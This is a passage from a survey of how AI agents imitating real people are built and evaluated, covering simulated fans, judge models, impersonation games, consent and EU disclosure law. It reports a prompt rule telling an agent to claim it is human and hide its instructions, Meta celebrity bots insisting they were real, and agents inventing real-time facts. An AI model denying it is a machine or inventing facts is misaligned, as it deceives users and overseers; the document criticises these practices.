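Simulated users also tend to drift from their profiles. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few kind words from a therapist. A simulated fan who starts out sceptical could change their mind just as easily, and the judge would credit the agent for persuading them.

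Abdulhai and colleagues measure drift in three ways, each with a judge model that decides whether two pieces of text are consistent (1) or not (0). Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the simulated person's replies r₁ to r_T with the description P in the prompt:

consistency = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

Here J is the judge's decision and T is the number of replies. If seven of ten replies fit the description, the score is 0.7. Line-to-line consistency checks each reply against all earlier ones, and a single contradiction reduces that reply's score to zero. In question-and-answer consistency, a model uses the conversation so far to answer questions about the person, and the judge compares these answers with ones taken from the description.

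They then used the first of these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded replies more likely. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised prompt-to-line consistency by 58.5 percent in open conversation, 37.6 percent for simulated patients and 20.6 percent for simulated students. Human ratings also favoured the trained version, which matters because a model trained against a judge can learn to raise its score without improving. It is harder to assess how well the judge agrees with people, because the paper gives the average agreement as 76.7 percent in its text and 80.0 percent in a table.

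All three scores measure consistency within a simulation, so a simulated fan could score perfectly without behaving like any real follower. Abdulhai and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may penalise a justified change of mind. This matters for testing a creator's agent because a sceptical fan who can never be persuaded reveals as little about the agent's explanations as one who agrees at once.

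### An audience built from comments

MindEcho's loyal fan is a composite of everyone who commented on a creator's videos. Combining the commenters removes the differences that make an audience hard to please. Some later systems keep more of this variety. They were designed to give creators feedback on videos, but their simulated viewers could also talk to a creator's agent.

*Proxona* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) divides a YouTube channel's audience into groups based on viewers' comments. GPT-4 summarises the comments and proposes categories that distinguish the viewers. For a cooking channel, one category might be expertise, with values such as amateur cook and professional chef. GPT-4 then labels individual comments with these values, a clustering program groups comments with similar labels and wording, and GPT-4 turns each group into a persona with a name, a job and reasons for watching.

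The labelled comments are the 200 longest on the channel, plus up to three from each video not represented in those 200. Long comments contain more information, but the people who write them are unusual. Followers who write short comments such as "Hindsight" or "Thanks, boss" would hardly ever influence a persona, though a creator's agent will receive many such messages. The method also treats each comment as a separate viewer, so it can't capture how one person's behaviour varies.

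Evaluators found Proxona's personas more complete and more diverse than ones GPT-4 wrote directly from the same comments, but the directly written ones seemed more like real viewers. In conversation, Proxona's personas misreported the channel's content in 10 of 203 replies. If a simulated fan asks about a video the creator never made, the agent being tested could also talk as if it existed. Choi and colleagues present the personas as a way to explore who might be watching and don't claim that they replicate actual viewers.

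*Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026) models individual commenters. One model reads 30 comments by a single YouTube user and describes the user's emotions, thinking, interests and way of joining in. A second model compares the description with the comments and lists what is missing or too vague, and a further step rewrites the description. One draft described a user with a taste for crude jokes about animals but left out that the user also liked to correct other people's mistakes. The second model flagged the omission, and the final version included this trait.

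The simulated viewers are much less polite than MindEcho's fans. One complained that a character in a generated film was holding up his phone "like he's trying to catch Wi-Fi from space". Students used such feedback, along with comments from simulated film critics, to revise a ten-minute film. Twenty people at a school screening rated the original version 2.4 out of 5 on average and the revised one 4.1. But they were rating the film, for which the students had made the creative decisions, and nobody checked whether the simulated viewers reacted as the real commenters would have. A simple check would be to build a persona from 20 of a user's 30 comments and compare its reactions to other videos with the user's remaining ten comments.

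The results for *SimTube* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2024) suggest that asking people whether simulated comments seem real is a poor test. SimTube generates comments on unpublished videos. It takes personas that suit the video's topic from an existing collection of more than 8,000 instead of modelling the channel's own audience, and uses real YouTube comments only as examples of style. Twenty-five people rated its comments as more relevant, more helpful and more believable than real comments on the same videos.

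The simulated comments averaged 286 characters, compared with 86 for the real ones, and were less varied in meaning. Real viewers often write brief or off-topic comments, which raters may find less convincing than a thoughtful paragraph. A builder who selects simulated fans for believability could therefore end up with fans who write unusually well. The personas made no significant difference to the ratings.

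### One simulator for each person

The most direct way to simulate a particular fan is to train a model on that fan's messages. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* for five volunteers who enjoyed chatting with role-playing agents. Each volunteer wrote about 1,000 messages and rated the agent's replies while chatting. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate low-rank adapter on each volunteer's messages. The simulators received no written profile, so they had to learn the volunteer's habits from the messages. The training data also included where conversations ended, so a simulator can end a conversation instead of replying.

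A judge model tested the simulators by comparing the next message from a real conversation kept out of training with the simulator's version and trying to pick the human one. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the simulator's half the time. Another judge scored how well each message fitted the volunteer's earlier ones.

| Simulator | Judge picked it as human | Fit with the volunteer (0–100) |
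|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, unmodified | 0.2% | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompted | 18.0% | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompted with a profile | 24.2% | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, fine-tuned on the volunteer | 56.1% | 77.6 |

MindEcho's loyal fan is the third type of simulator, a prompted model with a profile, which a judge could usually spot. Fine-tuning made a far larger difference than the profile did. For one volunteer, the judge preferred the simulator 68 percent of the time, which is also a flaw, because a perfect copy would score 50 percent. The test covers only one message at a time, each following a real conversation. In use, a simulator has to build on its own earlier messages, so small oddities could accumulate. The percentages exclude empty responses, so they don't show whether the simulators ended conversations when the volunteers would have.

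Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports letting the agent and the fan create their own conversation, as MindEcho does. Many tests make every agent continue the same prepared dialogue. Zhu and colleagues took five real conversations and rewrote the character's side in better or worse prose, without changing the events. Four models then wrote continuations, which scored an average of 4.64 out of 5 after the better prose and 4.30 after the worse. The effect ranged from 0.10 points for GPT-5.1 to 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the prepared dialogue can change which agent ranks higher.

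Zhu and colleagues' results are less encouraging for MindEcho's fixed list of qualities. They took pairs of replies that a volunteer had rated differently within one conversation and checked whether a judge model ranked them in the same order. Guessing would match the volunteer's order half the time. A judge using a general rubric for good role-play matched it 48.0 percent of the time. With a rubric written from that volunteer's past ratings, the judge matched it 55.1 percent of the time, and 61.3 percent when it could also see the volunteer's next message. The gains are modest, but the results suggest that a general rubric may be almost no help in predicting which reply a particular user liked better.

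The five simulators also favoured different agents. Qwen3-Max came first of 16 models with one simulated volunteer (4.37 out of 5) and thirteenth with another (2.83). A composite fan would hide this disagreement. The volunteers didn't rate all 16 models themselves, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed with their simulators.

Few creators could copy this method directly. Zhu and colleagues had roughly 800 training examples for each volunteer, far more than a follower who has left 30 comments provides, and public comments differ from private chat messages. A creator who already runs an agent could train simulators on its chat logs, if the followers agreed.

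Taste also matters less for a creator's agent than for the fictional characters in this study, because pleasing a follower doesn't make the agent more faithful to the creator. A realistic simulated fan's questions are more useful for measuring fidelity than its opinions. The simulated fan can send the agent the vague, rude or one-word messages that real followers send, and a separate judge with access to the creator's transcripts and real replies can score the answers.

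## Whether people who know the person can tell

Judge models and simulated fans are substitutes for people who know the target person. Several research teams have recruited people who do know the target and asked them to tell the imitation from the original. The results depend heavily on how well the participants know the person, and in what way.

### The same agents, two audiences

Guo and colleagues had two groups of judges rank the volunteer's real replies to the 60 prompts alongside replies from five versions of the agent. Seven judges were acquaintances who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The other five were strangers who had read a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographic details.

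The strangers ranked replies from the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B model with A-Mem, its store of linked notes, above the volunteer's own (p = 0.00000005, so a gap this large would almost never arise by chance). The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's replies first, ahead of the best simulation (p = 0.006), and ranked the strangers' favourite among the worst.

The answers to the question about big and small cities suggest why. The answer strangers liked best weighed both sides in smooth sentences, while the volunteer answered "Big cities" and gave a reason. Strangers have no way of knowing that the volunteer is less balanced than that.

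A p-value shows how surprising a result would be if there were no real preference, but not how strong the preference is. If every judge ranked the replies to all 60 prompts, these p-values imply that the strangers preferred the machine's reply in about two thirds of comparisons, and the acquaintances preferred the real reply to the best simulation in only about 56 percent. The tests also treat every ranking as independent, although all the rankings came from the same 12 people and concerned one volunteer. The two groups clearly differed, but the acquaintances often preferred the best simulation to their friend's real reply.

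### Three minutes with a friend or a machine

IMPersona, by Shi and colleagues, used three-minute chats, which let participants ask follow-up questions, unlike judges who rank finished replies. The study had 114 participants and 12 target people. Some chats were with the real person and others with a model, and the software timed the model's messages to match the person's typing speed. After each chat, participants learned which one they had been talking to.

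The best model, a fine-tuned Llama with retrieved memories, passed as the person in 44.44 percent of chats. The real people passed in 70.53 percent, so participants mistook someone they knew for a machine almost three times in ten. The model's score should therefore be compared with 70.53 percent rather than 100. The 26-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

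A participant could reject a partner for sounding like a machine or for not sounding like the friend, and the pass rate doesn't show which. GPT-4o, which had a sample chat and the same memory system, passed only 5.41 percent of the time, largely because it was too polished and enthusiastic. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it reproduced any particular person.

Participants who were close to the person weren't better at telling the agent from the real person. Only the type of model, participants' experience with AI and how often they texted the person significantly predicted whether they answered correctly. Friends and siblings struggled if they rarely exchanged messages with the person, presumably because they had little to compare the chat with.

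The most reliable way to expose a model was to ask about the present, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. But questions about current events test access to information more than likeness, because an agent with web search could describe the halftime show without imitating its target any better.

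### The person and an impostor in one chat

In Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator talks to two anonymous players in the same chat, the target and an impersonator, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is the target. Each round has a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent interrogators from simply asking questions like what they gave the target for the target's last birthday.

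Ten groups of three people who knew each other well first played without any AI. The interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, or 56.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Ten minutes of planning an elephant rescue may reveal too little about a person to identify them. Interrogators who guessed wrong were still 72 percent confident on average.

The team then tested a system that used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ten years of the lead author's messages to imitate him. The 20 participants were friends who had known him for two to 13 years, and nobody told them beforehand that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the system took the author's place against a friend who tried to impersonate him, and the interrogators chose the system as the real author in seven. In 20 other rounds, the system played against the author himself, and the interrogators chose the author in 13.

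Neither result differs reliably from chance. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Of these, 120 contain exactly seven heads, 45 contain eight, 10 contain nine and one contains ten, so

P(7 or more heads) = (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.17

Seven or more tails would be just as surprising, so the figure doubles to p = 0.34. Interrogators who guessed at random would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The same calculation for 13 of 20 gives p = 0.26. Researchers usually require p below 0.05, which would have taken 9 of 10 rounds or 15 of 20.

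These results don't show that the system was as convincing as the author, either. The 95 percent confidence interval for identifying him runs from 43 to 82 percent, which includes both guessing and a high rate of detection. If friends can really identify him 65 percent of the time, an experiment would need about 90 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. The author was also answering two chats at once in these rounds, which may have made him seem less like himself.

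The interviews afterwards are more informative than the scores. Several friends noticed that the system overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, when he usually saves it for the end. One friend insulted its competence and became suspicious when it didn't push back. When asked, only six of the 20 said they had suspected an AI.

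In the games without AI, most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as emojis and typos, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values and preferences. Topics like skyscraper elephants give people little opportunity to express considered opinions, so the game tests tone and temperament far more than knowledge.

### From private messages to public content

All three experiments used private messages, and the judges who knew the person knew them personally. An agent built from a creator's public content will mostly talk to followers, who know the creator only through that content.

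Followers have fewer private facts to test an agent with. One interrogator in the Personal Imitation Game recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system had seen the same exchange and failed to respond to it. A follower's knowledge of a creator comes from the videos. An agent with retrieval can search all of them, and may well retrieve a remark from three years ago that the follower has forgotten.

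The finding about texting frequency suggests that a follower who reads a creator's comments every day could be a better judge of the agent's comments than the creator's brother. Working with someone may not be enough to judge their agent well, since most of the finance influencer's colleagues failed the screening test for raters.

Questions about the present should also help people spot a creator's agent. A follower could ask about yesterday's video or a product that came out this week, and an agent with an old archive would have to guess or admit that it didn't know. Exaggerated habits may be an even bigger problem, because a famous catchphrase is the easiest thing for a model to copy.

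Followers would probably spot an imitation less often than these judges did. The judges in all three experiments were trying to identify a particular person, and those in the chats knew that some partners were impostors. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation people tend to assume that others are who they say they are.

### Scholars and a public record

An older experiment is closer to the case of a creator because it used a philosopher's published work. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

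The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had expected 80 percent. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs scored 48 percent. Another 98 people with no special background only had to pick the answer written by a human philosopher, and they did little better than guessing.

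These percentages aren't directly comparable with the results for friends because the tests offer different numbers of options. The correction for guessing used with multiple-choice tests puts them on one scale, where 0 means guessing and 100 means always recognising the person. For IMPersona, the correction can start from the accuracy that judges would have had with equal numbers of real and machine partners, which is (70.53 + 55.56) / 2, or about 63 percent.

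| Judges and task | Correct | By guessing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, with a human impostor (Wellyanto and colleagues) | 56.7% | 50% | 13 |
| Acquaintances, with the best model (Shi and colleagues) | 63.0% | 50% | 26 |
| Friends, with the AI system (Wellyanto and colleagues) | 65.0% | 50% | 30 |
| Blog readers, with GPT-3 (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | 48% | 20% | 35 |
| Dennett experts, with GPT-3 (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | 51% | 20% | 39 |

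The experts may have done better than the friends only because GPT-3's answers were easier to detect. GPT-3 was already an old model in 2023, and a current one would probably fool more experts. The comparison between experts and blog readers is more informative because both groups saw the same answers. The experts did only slightly better, which suggests that well-read amateurs can recognise a public thinker nearly as well as specialists can.

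An expert can mistake a machine's answer for Dennett's without misunderstanding Dennett, because there is no error to find if the model states one of his well-known positions correctly. Experts may therefore be more useful for finding mistakes than for identifying the original.

A project on Abraham Lincoln grew out of the historian Rick Halpern's comments on a system that plays America's founders. *The Halpern Memo* (Thomas, 2026) records his objection that the system called up a person by name without specifying a date, although Lincoln in 1858 was not the same as Lincoln in 1863. *The Miranda Hypothesis* (Thomas, 2026) describes a later version of the resulting test, in which agents play Lincoln at four points in his life: as a congressman in 1847, in the debates of 1858, in 1860, and as wartime president from 1862 to 1865. Each agent receives either Lincoln's own writings from the period,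 a modern biography, or just the date. The plan is to ask five questions for each combination of period and input, for a total of 60 answers.

An expert who doesn't know which material the agent received then scores each answer:

score = 0.40 × freedom from anachronism + 0.35 × consistency with the documents + 0.25 × plausibility in context

The scoring gives no separate points for voice, because prose that sounds like the period can make a modern argument seem authentic. Thomas predicts that agents given only a date will be the most anachronistic and that the biography will make agents coherent but misleading.

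Thomas gives an example but has not reported results. When asked when a president may go to war without Congress, an agent playing the Lincoln of 1847 defended decisive presidential action. It added that history had "vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union", although that crisis was still more than a decade away. In a February 1848 letter, the real Lincoln argued that Congress should hold the power to make war because rulers had so often dragged their people into wars. Someone who knows Lincoln mainly from films might find the agent's answer convincing.

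The design may favour agents that are given documents, because the expert judges consistency partly against those documents and an agent given only a date has none. The plan also includes only one answer to each question in each condition, although Thomas says the model's answers often vary. Collecting several answers would show whether a difference came from the documents or from chance.

The same kind of test would work for a creator who has changed their mind. A long-time editor of the skincare creator's videos could check whether an agent meant to portray the creator in 2026 still gives advice that the creator withdrew in 2024.

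Experts can also be involved without judging the replies. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes a life-size digital Theodore Roosevelt that talks to hundreds of museum visitors a day. Curators correct the transcriptions and descriptions of about 300,000 archive records, but the digital Roosevelt can also draw on records they haven't reviewed. The paper reports practical lessons from running the exhibit but no controlled test of its fidelity to Roosevelt. Most visitors are in the same position as the strangers in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so their enjoyment is not evidence that Roosevelt would have agreed with the answers.

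### Asking the person

In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Anna Strasser explains that Dennett was a good subject for the GPT-3 experiment partly because he was alive and could say what he thought of the results. That check isn't possible for agents based on Lincoln or Roosevelt.

A more systematic method is to give the person and the agent the same new questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, did this in the 19 studies of survey-based digital twins that Wellyanto and colleagues cite. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy as

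accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's / range of the scale)

They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
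| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but a model given no information about the person was almost as accurate. The correlation of 0.197 shows that the twins captured little of what made each person different. Accuracy can be high even when the twins' answers don't distinguish one person from another. Suppose four people rate a product 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and all four twins answer 4. The average distance is 0.5, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875.

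A creator's agent can look accurate for the same reason. If the skincare creator agrees with standard advice on most questions, an agent that always gives standard advice will usually match her, but it will miss the counter-intuitive opinions that set her apart. A builder with agents for 30 skincare creators could ask all the creators and agents the same questions, then check whether each agent differs from the other agents in the same way its creator differs from the other creators. With a single creator, the builder can at least compare the agent with a model told only to play a skincare creator.

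Correlating one person's answers with the agent's across many questions is less revealing, because a model could achieve a high correlation just by knowing which answers are popular with everyone. Peng, Gui and colleagues note that an earlier study of digital twins built from interviews found much higher correlations with this method.

People don't always answer the same question consistently either. In an earlier test of the same survey-based twins, the twins' accuracy was 72 percent. This was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people matched their own previous answers, which was therefore about 82 percent (0.72 / 0.88). A builder should therefore ask the creator some questions twice, some weeks apart, before counting every disagreement as the agent's mistake.

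### Which judge notices which failure

Each kind of judge can compare a reply with different evidence. The table combines experimental results with some inference, particularly for followers, because none of the experiments tested a creator's own followers.

| Judge | Most likely to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Confusing or irrelevant replies | A sensible reply that the person would never give |
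| Regular followers | Overused catchphrases, the wrong manner, reversals of often-repeated opinions | Errors about rarely mentioned views |
| Experts on the person's work | Wrong arguments, outdated views, knowledge the person lacked | Jokes or warmth that are out of character |
| Friends who often message the person | Exaggerated habits, missing shared memories, failure to push back | Errors in a field they don't know |
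| The person | Opinions they don't hold, including on new subjects | Habits they don't know they have |

The person being imitated should answer each new question before seeing the agent's reply, because a fluent reply might persuade them that they would have said the same thing. They may also reject an accurate imitation of one of their irritating habits, so followers or friends are better judges of tone.

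Disagreement between the judges can help the builder find the fault. If followers accept a reply about a new sunscreen but the creator says it is wrong, the agent has probably copied the creator's tone but invented the opinion. If the creator agrees with the advice but followers find the reply strange, the builder should work on the tone.

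## Consent, disclosure and faithful repetition of errors

An agent can give bad advice and still satisfy the creator, the followers and every judge model, because the creator would have given the same advice. Tests of fidelity reward agents for repeating the creator's errors. If a health creator tells followers to skip breakfast, an agent that recommends breakfast loses marks, regardless of medical opinion.

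### When the creator is wrong

MindEcho's prompt and training both push the model to follow the creator's material over its own views. Xu and colleagues warn that the transcripts may contain harmful language but describe no check on whether the advice in them is sound.

How much this matters depends on the subject. One of the creators' counter-intuitive opinions is that almond or oat milk improves milk tea, which is harmless unless someone has a nut allergy. Another is that medicine greatly underestimates the role of self-healing and mental state in treating disease. That creator wants psychological support to supplement clinical treatment, not replace it. A chatty reply could easily omit that qualification, and a follower with a serious illness might take it as a reason to delay treatment.

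An agent has good reason to answer as the creator would. The follower chose it over an ordinary assistant to hear this creator's view, so giving standard advice instead would mislead the follower and misrepresent the creator. The correction could also be wrong, since a model's own answer tends to be the mainstream view in its training data. For example, one MindEcho creator warns that overusing oil-control products can make acne worse, and a model that overrode this warning would probably not help the follower.

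The case for correcting errors starts with the difference between a video and a conversation. Most viewers understand that a video addresses everybody, but an agent answers one follower's question about their own situation, under the creator's name. Suppose the follower mentions taking insulin, which can make skipping a meal dangerous. The health creator would quite possibly warn them if asked in person, but the agent may repeat a retrieved passage meant for healthy people. In this case, an agent that responded more as the creator would in person would also be safer.

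In other cases the creator would give the bad advice. A builder can then leave the answer as it is and add a visibly separate, neutrally worded note below it that standard medical advice differs. A link to the video and its date would let the follower check the source. The note doesn't misrepresent the creator, and a fidelity test can score the answer without it.

MindEcho's filter for counter-intuitive opinions already produces a list that could trigger these notes. But its quota keeps at least half of every creator's opinions, so the notes would appear so often that followers would soon stop reading them. A builder would do better to limit the notes to health, money and law, and have someone qualified review the list. For a question like the one about insulin, a note isn't enough, and the agent should tell the follower to ask a doctor.

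Some errors come from the model rather than the creator. Peng and colleagues report that SIBPersona invents answers when followers ask for real-time information, which the model doesn't have. On a forum for investors, an invented remark about today's share price could cost a follower money and damage the influencer's reputation. Such a reply can't be defended as faithful to the influencer, who never said it.

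### The skincare brand

Despite the filter for promotions, MindEcho's answer about the skin barrier recommends a Uriage cream and describes the brand's repair ingredients as "genuinely effective". Either the filter missed some promotions or the creator also praised the brand in videos that didn't count as promotions.

A follower needs to know whether Uriage paid the creator to praise the cream. If it did, the agent is repeating an advertisement without any sponsorship label that the original video carried, and it may keep doing so long after the contract has ended. If the creator simply likes the cream, removing the recommendation would make the agent less faithful. Often the builder can't tell from a transcript whether praise was paid for, but the creator can provide a list of paid partnerships and their dates.

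Platforms and brands have an interest in such replies. Xu and colleagues suggest using the "wealth of product recommendation data" in creators' videos to build recommendation systems. This is fine if the follower knows who is paying. But a recommendation made in a private conversation, in the voice of someone the follower trusts, is likely to be more persuasive than a banner advertisement, so an undisclosed payment matters more.

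### Telling followers that they are talking to a machine

The prompt for MindEcho's agents contains the rule "You are real, with emotions and a physical body", followed by a denial that the agent is an AI. Another rule forbids the agent to mention its instructions. Without these rules, a model trained as an assistant may announce that it is an AI and spoil the imitation. The rules did little harm in Xu and colleagues' tests, where the agents talked to simulated fans, but a real follower who sincerely asks whether the creator is there would get a false answer.

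In the European Union, a public agent that followed these rules would probably break the law. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It puts some duties on providers, who develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name, and others on deployers, who use a system professionally under their own authority. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) explain these duties, which would affect a creator's agent as follows.

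| Duty | Who has it | Where it matters for a creator's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | Any chat with followers |
| Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form | Provider | Generated replies, including any in a cloned voice |
| Label deep fakes | Deployer | Audio or video that imitates the creator |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Some public posts, unless a person reviews them and someone takes editorial responsibility |

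A company that retrains somebody else's system on a creator's videos and offers the result under its own name becomes a provider. It has a provider's duties even if it charges nothing, releases the system as open source or operates from outside the EU. A fan who builds an agent purely for fun has no deployer duties, but the company that supplies the tool still has provider duties. A creator who regularly earns money from a channel can't claim the exemption for personal use.

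The information must be clear and must reach people by their first interaction at the latest. The guidelines call for people to be "effectively and consistently informed". A builder who added a notice above the chat window but kept MindEcho's prompt would have difficulty meeting that standard, because the agent would deny the notice when someone asked. The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes this exception as limited in scope, and it seems unlikely to cover an agent that speaks in the first person under a real creator's name.

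The guidelines are less strict about disclosure in research. For example, scientists who test whether people can tell an AI system from a human in spoken conversation don't have to disclose the AI as long as the system serves only research. The games in which friends tried to identify a person would make little sense if the machine were labeled. The duty to disclose applies once anyone also offers the system for another purpose, such as when a company copies a research prompt into a product.

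Companies that ignore the duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the changes did not alter the substance of the transparency duties. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rules on machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The duties to inform users and to mark output therefore now apply to both older and newer agents.

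An easy fix to the prompt would let the agent speak in the first person and use the creator's greetings and opinions, but still answer truthfully when a follower asks whether it is a machine. This fits Andersson and Elmqvist's rule that an agent may represent a person but never impersonate them. The change should reduce fidelity only slightly, since few questions about skincare require the agent to claim to have a body.

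Users can't tell from an "AI" label whether the creator approved the agent, how old its material is or whether anyone checks its replies. According to the guidelines, a system that meets the transparency duties can still be unlawful in other respects.

### What the creator agreed to

Xu and colleagues paid the creators for permission to use their data in academic research. That permission doesn't cover an agent that talks to a creator's followers, and the paper describes no way for a creator to withdraw. They also offer the data set for others to use. A creator who agreed in 2024 may not have foreseen how much more closely a later model could imitate them using the same 300 videos.

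Peng and colleagues obtained explicit consent from all the influencers they imitated and released none of the raw posts or comments. They recommend that companies that later deploy such agents create them only for influencers who have explicitly authorised them, have a person review replies before publication, and let influencers deactivate their agents or withdraw consent. The project was a collaboration with CMoney, which owns the forum. An influencer whose audience is on that forum might find it awkward to refuse CMoney, so a right to withdraw later is especially valuable.

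Human review may be practical for comments, even with an agent meant to answer at any hour. The influencers averaged about nine exchanges a day, and the busiest had about 24. One employee could read that many drafts, though an agent that also answered comments the influencer used to ignore would produce more. Review is harder in live chat, because a follower won't wait hours for each message. A company could review only chat replies about sensitive subjects and send the rest immediately.

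How easily a creator can withdraw depends on the agent's architecture. If the creator's material sits in its own retrieval store and its own low-rank adapter, the company can delete both without affecting other agents. If one adapter was trained on a thousand people, properly removing one of them means retraining it without that person's material. Nobody can recall weights that other people have already downloaded. Creators should ask about the architecture before signing.

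For InterviewSim, Li and colleagues used public interviews with 1,000 people after an institutional ethics review, and they do not report asking those people for consent. They did limit what they released, replacing names with codes and publishing no transcripts, source addresses, trained models or working agents. They concede that collecting public interviews to simulate someone creates risks beyond those of ordinary viewing, including impersonation, unauthorised commercial use and targeted persuasion. They also acknowledge that the people simulated get no direct benefit and may be harmed by an inaccurate simulation.

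Keeping the names secret protects these people from anyone who might misuse the agents, but it also keeps them from learning that they have been simulated, so they can't object. Asking 1,000 public figures for consent would have been slow, and refusals would have made the sample less representative. These are serious reasons for not asking in a study that measures methods and releases no agents, but they would not justify putting even one of the agents online.

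A creator can't consent for everyone in the data. Peng and colleagues rely on the forum's terms of service to cover their use of followers' comments, which they anonymised. Most members probably never imagined that their insults to the creator would help train an imitation. Consent is a bigger problem with private messages. Wellyanto and colleagues note that when one commercial assistant gained access to users' message archives, the strongest public objection was that the people at the other end of the conversations had never agreed to it.

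### Agents that reached the public

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of celebrities. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. In several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real people, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet. Users had also made bots of child celebrities.

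Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but a spokesman said the celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Some had no label, and a bot that insisted it was Taylor Swift contradicted any label it carried. Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before the report appeared and declined to comment on the removals. The employee's bots, which the company described as product testing, had received more than 10 million interactions by then.

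The same report describes an AI persona that Meta created with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Meta later ran a variant, which invited a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems to visit it in New York City. He fell and died on his way there. The report doesn't describe what Jenner had agreed to, but the case shows why a contract should cover later versions of a persona as well as the first, and why followers' safety can't depend on the creator's consent alone.

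The writing tool Grammarly had an "Expert Review" feature that gave paying users AI feedback on their writing "inspired by" named people. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* lists Stephen King and Steven Pinker among them, alongside little-known academics, and reports that none of the people named appear to have given permission. The feature was not a full role-playing agent because it did not hold conversations as these people, but it used their reputations to sell advice. In a disclaimer reproduced in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Grammarly denied any affiliation with the experts or endorsement by them.

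Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026) reported that the journalist Julia Angwin found her name in the feature and filed a proposed class action in New York in March 2026 against Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. According to ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent*, the complaint alleges that the feature had run since August 2025, about seven months before most of the people named in it reportedly noticed. Superhuman disabled the feature before any court had ruled on whether it was legal, and promised to redesign it to give experts more control.

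Angwin objected to the quality of the advice as well as to the use of her name. She said in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits the feature credited to her "were making the sentences worse". A more accurate imitation would have resolved her complaint about quality but strengthened her objection to the use of her name, because a tool that really edited like her could compete with her for work. Creators who sell consultations or courses face the same problem, because an accurate imitation made without their consent protects their reputation but threatens their income.

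### Rights over a name and a manner

The main American law in these disputes is the right of publicity, which restricts the commercial use of a person's identity. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) distinguishes this right, which concerns the use of a person's name, likeness, voice or professional reputation, from copyright, which concerns the copying of their creative work. An agent built from a creator's videos can raise both issues, since the builder copies the videos to train it and uses the creator's name to attract followers. A licence for the videos therefore doesn't necessarily include permission to answer as the creator.

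Angwin's suit relies on California's version of the right, including section 3344 of the state's Civil Code. An earlier case under that section concerned Reface, an app that puts users' faces on images of other people. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* describes how a reality television contestant sued the app's maker over the use of his image. In September 2023, a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim and held that federal copyright law did not override it. The ruling let the case continue without deciding who was right.

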